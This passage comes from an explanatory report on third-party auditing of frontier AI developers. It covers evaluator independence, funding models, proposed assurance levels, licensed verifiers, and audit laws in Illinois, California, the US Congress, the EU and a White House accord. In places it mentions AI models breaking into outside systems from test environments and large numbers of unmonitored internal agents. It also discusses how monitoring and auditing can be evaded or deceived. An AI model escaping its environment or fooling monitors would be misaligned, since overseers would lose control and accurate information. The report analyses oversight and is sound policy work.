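Accenture seems to fail the second condition, unless "significant" means a large share of its total revenue. It does better against Anthropic's own test of independence. Anthropic rules out share ownership and says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, and a firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one partner. The letter's condition is better, because Enron was also a small part of Andersen's revenue.

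Even so, the letter's minimum conditions would leave much of the developer-pays model in place. A developer could still choose its evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and decline to hire it again after a harsh report.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which released the letter, represents twelve research organisations. Its rule against other business would exclude some consulting firms that compete with its members for this work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also questions how independent the members are. Many share funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing AI risks, and some share people. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and used to advise Transluce. These links could lead several evaluators to make the same mistakes, so agreement between METR and Transluce is weaker evidence than agreement between two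 groups with nothing in common. The links don't, however, give the members a reason to please a developer.

### Ways to change who pays and who chooses

Most of the proposed remedies change who pays or who chooses, but they don't by themselves force a developer to give access.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Each developer |
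| Public money | Taxpayers | Usually a government body | Each developer, unless the law requires access |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator and developer, by agreement | Each developer |
| Random assignment | Any of the above | Chance | Each developer, unless it must accept the result |
| Cooling-off period | No change | No change | No change |

**A pooled fund** would work a little like Gujarat's central payments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Similarly, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. It grew into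 the TÜV inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

A shared fund would remove an evaluator's reason to favour one developer over another, but developers might all prefer lenient assessments and jointly pressure the fund. Companies could also leave a voluntary fund, since each would save perhaps $30 million a year and still benefit from public trust in the industry. Compulsory fees, like those that pay for the American audit inspectors, would prevent companies from opting out but would need a law.

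Public money makes it easier for an evaluator to insist on access, since the government that pays can also pass laws. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". However, governments also buy AI products, want their own countries' companies to succeed, and change their priorities. In 2025, for example, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An evaluator that depends on a government grant may be as reluctant to embarrass a minister as a paid evaluator is with a client.

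Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far, and it lets METR turn down developers' money. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. Donors can also decide which dangers get attention. If most of them worry about losing control of AI, evaluators may learn a lot about scheming and much less about privacy or discrimination.

**Random assignment** is the most direct way to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, but AI evaluators are not interchangeable. SecureBio's biology testers can't replace Goodfire's interpretability researchers. A new evaluator each year would also have to learn how the company's systems work.

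Random re-checks would need fewer evaluators. Suppose an evaluator reports 20 results and is too generous with five of them. If a second evaluator repeats four of the 20, chosen at random, there is a 72% chance of repeating at least one of the five. The method works much better for test scores than for opinions about a company's culture.

**Cooling-off periods** would stop evaluators from going straight to work for a company they had assessed. Without one, an evaluator might soften a report in the hope of a job, and AI companies can offer very high salaries. But the restriction would make evaluation less attractive to talented people, who are already scarce. Barring evaluation organizations from hiring people who recently left a developer would deprive them of much of their expertise. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may also own shares that they can't sell for some time.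 An evaluation organization with enough staff could keep them off any assessment of their former employer until they had sold their shares.

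## How accredited auditing would work

Even an independent evaluator needs a standard to measure a developer against, and readers need a way to tell whether the evaluator is reliable. Older industries meet both needs with a system in which a standard defines the requirements, an accreditor approves auditors, an auditor examines the company, and someone acts on the report.

### The four links

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is the nearest thing AI has to a general standard. It describes the policies, responsibilities and risk reviews a company should have for managing AI, but sets no limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard, and in 2026 its models got into outside organisations' systems from test environments. The certificate wasn't necessarily wrong, because a company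 can have sensible procedures and still make a serious mistake.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the firms that do the auditing. These bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 themselves and judge applicants against other standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for firms that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Some of these rules deal with conflicts of interest. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, someone who advised a company on its management system can't help audit it for two years afterwards.

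Accreditors also review each other under international agreements. This is easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because accreditors mostly work in different countries and seldom compete for the same clients.

An auditor's accreditation has to cover the specific work it does. A firm that certifies management systems can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it may never have tested whether a model can write working malware. A laboratory could seek accreditation for such a test, but it would first need a method that gives consistent results.

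Auditors then examine the company and decide whether it meets the standard. A management-system certificate normally lasts three years, and auditors check the company at least once a year during that time. This schedule is slow for AI, since Anthropic's safety framework went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

Finally, someone has to act on the audit's result. In the European Union, the makers of some high-risk products can't sell them without approval from a "notified body", a private assessor that a government has authorised. An AI developer that failed a voluntary audit could carry on as before unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator objected.

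### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out an unusually detailed plan for auditing the leading AI developers. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Some of these organisations would probably gain work or influence if the plan succeeded.

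The plan covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would check each company's claims, and would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would look at four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a model
- models behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
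- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead. A developer may run many models and show an auditor only the safest. It may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Components that are safe alone can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that works through hundreds of small steps. A company can also protect its public service well but leave the trained model's files easy to steal.

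Auditors would therefore study models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware matters because training or running a model uses chips. If a company can't explain what some of its chips were doing, it may have a system the auditors don't know about, or may not understand its own operations.

### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how well the company performed. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a developer's safeguards are terrible, while an AAL-1 audit could reach a favourable but weakly supported verdict.

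| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
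| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
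| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Fairly small hidden training runs; secret systems without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

*Summary of the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They describe the costs as very uncertain.*

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It lists METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The paper forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

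METR's recent work inside Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, because METR can talk to staff and use internal systems. But METR and Anthropic negotiated the terms themselves, whereas Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to be accredited.

A cost of a few million dollars a year shouldn't deter a leading developer, but it will find giving auditors access much harder to accept. At AAL-3, auditors could read internal messages about safety as staff wrote them, and the company could no longer pay the auditors itself.

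### Catching a company that hides things

An AI company could give auditors a safer model than the one its customers or staff use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, call this the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted, so regulators measured correctly but learned little about the cars' emissions on the road.

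At AAL-2, auditors would guard against this by comparing the statistical patterns in the two models' answers. They would also keep their test questions private and could plant distinctive material among them. If a later model recognised that material, the company had probably trained it on the test.

Other safeguards need no new technology. Auditors can choose log entries at random, compare the company's public statements with its internal documents, and pay rewards to employees who reveal a hidden system. Brundage and colleagues also think that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

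At the highest levels, as in arms control, the records that would prove a company honest are often the ones it most needs to keep secret. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. These proofs still take too much computing power for routine use on large models. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried another approach, in which secure hardware hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer. They tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

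### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a developer says, "our monitoring covers all internal use". An auditor would first have to establish what the terms mean. "Monitoring" could mean that a program checks every action, or only that the company stores a log. "Internal use" might exclude test runs, in which case the claim could be true even if the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

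At AAL-1, the auditor gets a description of the monitoring, a list of the company's 200 internal AI tools, a few interviews and a signed statement that the list is complete. The audit covers one of those tools. The auditor might make an agent in that tool do something suspicious but harmless, and see whether an alarm goes off. If it does, the auditor can fairly report finding no gap in the monitoring of that tool. The auditor still relies mostly on the company's word that the other 199 are monitored at all.

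An AAL-2 auditor could check a random sample of the list. If four of the 200 tools have no monitoring, an auditor who checks 30 has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the four. But no sample can include a tool the company left off the list.

At AAL-4, auditors would start from the chips instead. Suppose the company has 100,000 of them, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and training, customers and monitored internal use account for 2.35 million. The missing 50,000 hours are about 2% of the total, and some of the chips may have been idle or broken. But the gap is equivalent to about 2,080 chips running all day. If every eight chips can run 50 agents at once, that is enough for 13,000 unmonitored agents, more than ten times as many as were in contact with each other in the Hugging Face incident.

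The auditors would trace the missing hours through records that the company can't secretly alter, visit data centres at short notice and offer rewards to staff who report hidden systems. Several teams would do this separately. If their figures matched, they could state how much unmonitored use might remain. This wouldn't show that the monitoring works, because a program can check every action and still fail to recognise an attack.

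### What the public would learn

Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, an audit report would state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, the assurance level, their conclusions and reasoning, and what the company should fix. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would go on record. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

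An arbitrator would settle disagreements about what to remove. This would be an improvement, because METR had no one to appeal to when Anthropic removed evidence from its November report.

A certificate would also lapse when the facts it was based on changed. It would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and a significant change to either would trigger a review. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, assess each major release separately, and use software to monitor filters and settings for changes. A public website could show each developer's current auditor and latest findings, but readers couldn't use it to rank developers fairly if the auditors had measured each company mainly against its own policies.

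### Fathom's licensed verifiers

AVERI's plan leaves open whether governments should require audits. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI, proposes a more specific role for government. In its *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, a state or national government would set safety goals and authorise private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO would develop technical criteria for those goals and certify companies that volunteer.

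A government might decide, for example, that a model must not give a beginner significant help in making a biological weapon. One independent verification organization (IVO) might check this with expert questions, and another with a trial comparing people who use the model with people who don't. If researchers found a better test, either organization could adopt it without waiting for a new law.

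Accredited auditing is close to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written while he was a fellow at Fathom, describes a voluntary version.

Certified companies would get a seal of approval to show customers and some protection in court. Ball would shield certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes a milder option, a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified company took more than ordinary care. A court would start from that assumption, but an injured person could still win by producing evidence against it.

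The milder option seems better because, under a full shield, the victim of a misused model might get nothing from its developer even if the IVO had done a poor job. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't have prevented.

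Fathom says that a state's attorney general should license a body as an IVO only if it is sufficiently independent of the industry and has technical and legal credibility. In Ball's version, the government re-examines IVOs periodically and can withdraw a licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. An early version of SB 813, a California bill that later failed, would have let the attorney general act if a body lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

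A government might hesitate to withdraw an IVO's licence. If one IVO had certified four of the five leading American developers, withdrawing its licence would leave all four without certificates. Licensing more IVOs would reduce that problem but would also give each developer more chances to find a lenient one. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the related criticism that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them. This gives even a licensed IVO a conflict of interest.

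Fathom and AVERI also disagree about what to examine. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a Fathom staff member, describes verification as a "crash test" of products, not an audit of whether a company kept its word. A crash test would help a hospital choose a model, but it could easily miss dangerous agents that a developer uses only internally. An AVERI-style audit would cover those agents.

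The two groups have some ties. Fathom is one of AVERI's donors, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, and Ball advises AVERI. Fathom takes no donations from companies, including AI developers, according to a note on its copy of Axios' *Bill spotlight*.

### Who would demand an audit

Supporters of auditing hope that insurers, customers and investors would want audits even without pressure from governments.

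Insurers have a good reason to want accredited audits. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are pulling back mainly because they can't tell which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist.

Suppose half of an insurer's clients are careful and cost it $2 million each a year in claims, while the careless half cost $10 million each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge every client about $6 million. The careful clients find this too expensive and leave, so the insurer has to raise its price to $10 million. If a $500,000 audit can prove that a client is careful, that client can get insurance for $2.5 million, including the audit.

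Insurance can also strengthen a weak incentive to take care. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a house that costs $10,000 to fireproof. Fireproofing would save the owner $6,000 in expected damage and the neighbours $8,000, so the owner won't pay for it. But an insurer that covers the whole street would save $14,000, and can offer the owner a discount large enough to make fireproofing worthwhile. An insurer that covered a developer and thousands of its business customers would have a similar reason to insist on better safeguards.

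This may take a long time. CSIS notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to verify their clients' security properly. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to everyday losses from using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so premiums wouldn't fully reflect the danger of one.

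Large customers might move faster. Brundage told Fortune that big businesses may demand audits before they buy a model. If 500 companies would each spend $50,000 checking the same model, one $1 million audit that they all trusted would save them $24 million in total. Many businesses already won't buy software without a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on how well a company protects data, though no general law requires one. Desai reports that the American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company now offer SOC 2 together with a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly testing.

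But customers mostly worry about harm to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model might leak its clients' data. It has less reason to ask whether the developer's internal agents might attack somebody else. A developer that sells nothing to businesses can ignore their questions. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a company that doesn't prioritize selling to businesses.

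An investor who is about to put $1 billion into a developer could easily insist on an audit, because a serious accident might destroy much of the investment. After buying the shares, though, the investor might want any bad findings kept private. Pressure from investors could therefore lead to more audits without the public learning much from them.

### Whether there is anything to audit against

AI auditors have no equivalent of the hundreds of detailed accounting rules that a financial auditor can compare a company's books with. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury says she has to help every client define what a good result would be. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says there is no firm standard for what counts as sufficient testing. Both were talking about AI products in general, but frontier developers have the same problem.

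Auditors can start by checking a company's own claims, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change as the technology does. Brundage calls AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow.

This answers only part of the objection, because auditing companies only against their own promises would reward vague promises, just as counting broken promises does. Auditors also need a minimum standard that applies to every company, and nobody has written one in enough detail. For now, auditors are much better able to check a factual claim, such as how much of its internal AI use a company monitors, than to certify that the company is safe.

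### Too few auditors, and the case for existing firms

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. That may be enough to start. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months, auditing nine developers once a year would need 45 people. If each developer also released four major models a year, and assessing each one took six people two months, that would need another 36 people. But many of the specialists work for governments, and a biologist can't fill in for an expert on stolen model files. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover most developers at the lower levels but not at the highest.

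Desai would bring in firms that already assess cybersecurity and privacy. Her own firm, Schellman, would benefit, but her argument is reasonable. These firms have worked for decades under rules on competence, independence and quality review. The White House accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also admits that knowing how to assess a company's controls doesn't qualify someone to judge how a model behaves, or vice versa.

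Experience doesn't guarantee a good audit either. Arthur Andersen had audited companies for decades before its client Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest mixed teams, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole report and hires specialists for particular tests. This could work well if the lead auditor understands enough to challenge the specialists, rather than signing off on work it can't judge.

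They propose increasing the supply of auditors by creating a basic qualification, with extra ones in subjects such as biosecurity, and by offering part-time work to university researchers. They would also give auditors some legal protection for honest work, since a small nonprofit might otherwise avoid the riskiest models for fear that the developer would sue.

### Auditors who compete on leniency

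A careful auditor needs more time and charges more, so a careless one can take its clients. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut. He too has a commercial interest, though his point also applies to his competitors. He told Fathom that accreditors oversee the audit firms and make sure everyone follows the same rules.

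Accreditors can be lenient as well, because the firms they approve usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add a public-interest body like the one that inspects American financial auditors. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and it could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. Most of its board could come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Until such a body exists, accreditation would probably be better at keeping out incompetent firms than at stopping competent ones from going easy on a client.

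Short deadlines make leniency more likely. Brundage has warned against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic ones.

### What a certificate proves

Customers may read a certificate as proof that a model is safe. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Even an official approval can involve little independent checking. Brundage and colleagues recount that the American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

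Even an honest auditor misses some faults. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious fault in their safeguards, and an audit finds half of these faults and never fails a sound developer. About 18% of the developers that pass will still have a serious fault. If the audit finds 90% of the faults, only about 4% will. Both audits are worth having, but a buyer who sees only a seal can't tell which one the developer passed. The seal would be much more useful if it had to show the assurance level, the systems the auditor examined and the date.

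## What laws and the White House Accord require

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. European Union law requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and a voluntary code adds outside evaluators. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, but it is only a promise.

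Press coverage has been less clear about these differences than the texts of the laws and the accord. CIO Dive accurately described California's laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, but readers could easily mistake that for a requirement. CNBC (2026) called the accord the closest thing the industry has to a set of standards, although Illinois had passed its audit law months earlier.

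| | Who needs an outside check | Who may do it | Who picks and pays | What comes out | Start | If someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | The assessed company may pay | State criteria for IVOs; IVOs' yearly reports on their methods and funding | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | An IVO can lose its designation |
| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody | Registered auditors, for audits of controls that state law requires | The audited company may pay | A public list of auditors; audit reports go to the company | 1 January 2029 | The state can remove an auditor from the list |
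| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large developers; the largest also need an IVO | A competent third party; federally licensed IVOs | The developer hires its compliance auditor and may pay it | Safety frameworks and reports on new models; IVOs report to the government | Audits due within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
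| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Under the code, makers of models with "systemic risk", with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The signatory | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty |

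*Main terms as of early December 2026.*

### Illinois audits the company's own promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, passed the state House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as the first American law of its kind.

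The law counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach that total. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before need an audit, so a company that spent billions on a very capable model but had almost no revenue would be exempt.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, stolen model files and risks from models it uses only internally. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied and assesses its internal controls. But the company chooses its own risk thresholds, so it could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

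Illinois law requires an outside check on the company but doesn't clearly require outsiders to test its models. The company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply while involving them very little.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm that hires such experts for the job might qualify. The law doesn't require the auditor to be accredited, limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or stop it from changing auditors after a harsh report.

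It bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but doesn't define the term. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the term covers only shares, but could not if it covers a joint sales business. Developers pay their auditors, though the payment can't depend on the findings.

The company must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. It can also give the state's attorney general a redacted copy. Under these rules, Anthropic could probably have removed much of the same evidence from METR's November report.

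The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that refused to buy a $1 million audit and received the maximum fine each time would break even in the first year and lose $2 million in the second. Bad publicity would probably matter more. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so an unfavourable audit could give the attorney general evidence for a case. This gives the company another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

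Employees may hesitate to help auditors. Illinois law protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't mention outside auditors. An engineer who wants to tell an auditor about a hidden problem would need clearer protection. CNBC reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

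### California regulates auditors, not developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after legislators revived it in January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). A state Senate committee had held the bill back in May 2025, and some accounts still describe it as failed.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill changed a great deal between versions. At first, certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm its model caused. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

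The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider the IVOs' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that misleads people, has a serious conflict of interest or fails to follow proper standards. The law sets no deadline for approving the first IVO.

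SB 813 states that it doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Developers that hire one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so the law leaves the developer-pays model in place.

The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those companies will therefore have some influence over the criteria outsiders use to assess AI. Helping to set the criteria is much easier for them than assessing each other.

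The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework California already makes it publish, but not a research test of how well a model can hack.

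Auditors can't check their own work or look for a job with a client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from joining a client for a year after an audit, but the final version lets them accept a job as soon as they finish.

Registration is a weaker guarantee than accreditation. To register, auditors must describe their methods and list any qualifications, but they don't have to pass a test. The state must also note on its website that it doesn't endorse them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules instead of some of the new ones, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

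Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company that ordered it, and the company doesn't have to publish it. The report must include the results and identify any important evidence the auditor couldn't get. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". The final law regulates how auditors work more than that version did, but it still doesn't require anyone to order an audit.

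### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* would create national rules with two levels of outside checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026.

A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an assessment by a licensed IVO. The "very large" group would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

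The IVO would have a harder job than the compliance auditor, because it would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. The bill's general standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

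Small disagreements about risk could change an IVO's decision. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would estimate the expected loss at $50 billion and approve the company's precautions. Another that puts it at 3% would estimate $150 billion and reject them. Nobody can measure such probabilities accurately enough to say which IVO is right.

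To discourage leniency, the bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO would be spared if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, praises the power to revoke licences. It should make IVOs more careful, though some might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

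The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. This fits the sponsors' aim of sparing small companies, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office emphasised in a statement. But if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the department couldn't extend the rules to them without a new law.

The bill's penalties would be much tougher than those in Illinois. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. The government could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. In return, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing, probably including Illinois's audit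 requirement.

None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Connecticut, Virginia and Massachusetts are also considering or preparing their own outside checks, according to CNBC.

### Europe's code and its exceptions

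The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. The developer can do all this with its own staff.

The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the code or by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

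That chapter says companies should have independent external evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

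Both exceptions have a reasonable purpose, since qualified evaluators are scarce and repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste their time. But the developer is the first to decide whether its new model is similar enough to an old one. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets at most a summary.

The Commission has stronger powers than any other body in the table. Under the Act, it can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can therefore impose an evaluator that the developer didn't choose, though it doesn't have to do so for every model. It has also been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million.

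### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord is the only one of these arrangements with a deadline in 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
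- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which would give them more influence over what their auditors check.

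On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and set dates, CNA (2026) reported. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing other systems unexpectedly. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

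The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards those auditors might use. The auditors could point out gaps in a draft, but they would then be judging standards they had helped to write. The announced dates cover only hiring an auditor, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before any audit is completed or any findings are published.

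The account of the meeting names no auditors. OpenAI has presented its four November agreements as its answer to the accord, and Anthropic already works with Accenture and METR. It isn't clear which auditors the other four signatories will use. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so it could hardly audit all six companies at once. Large accounting and consulting firms may get much of the work.

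### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's laws

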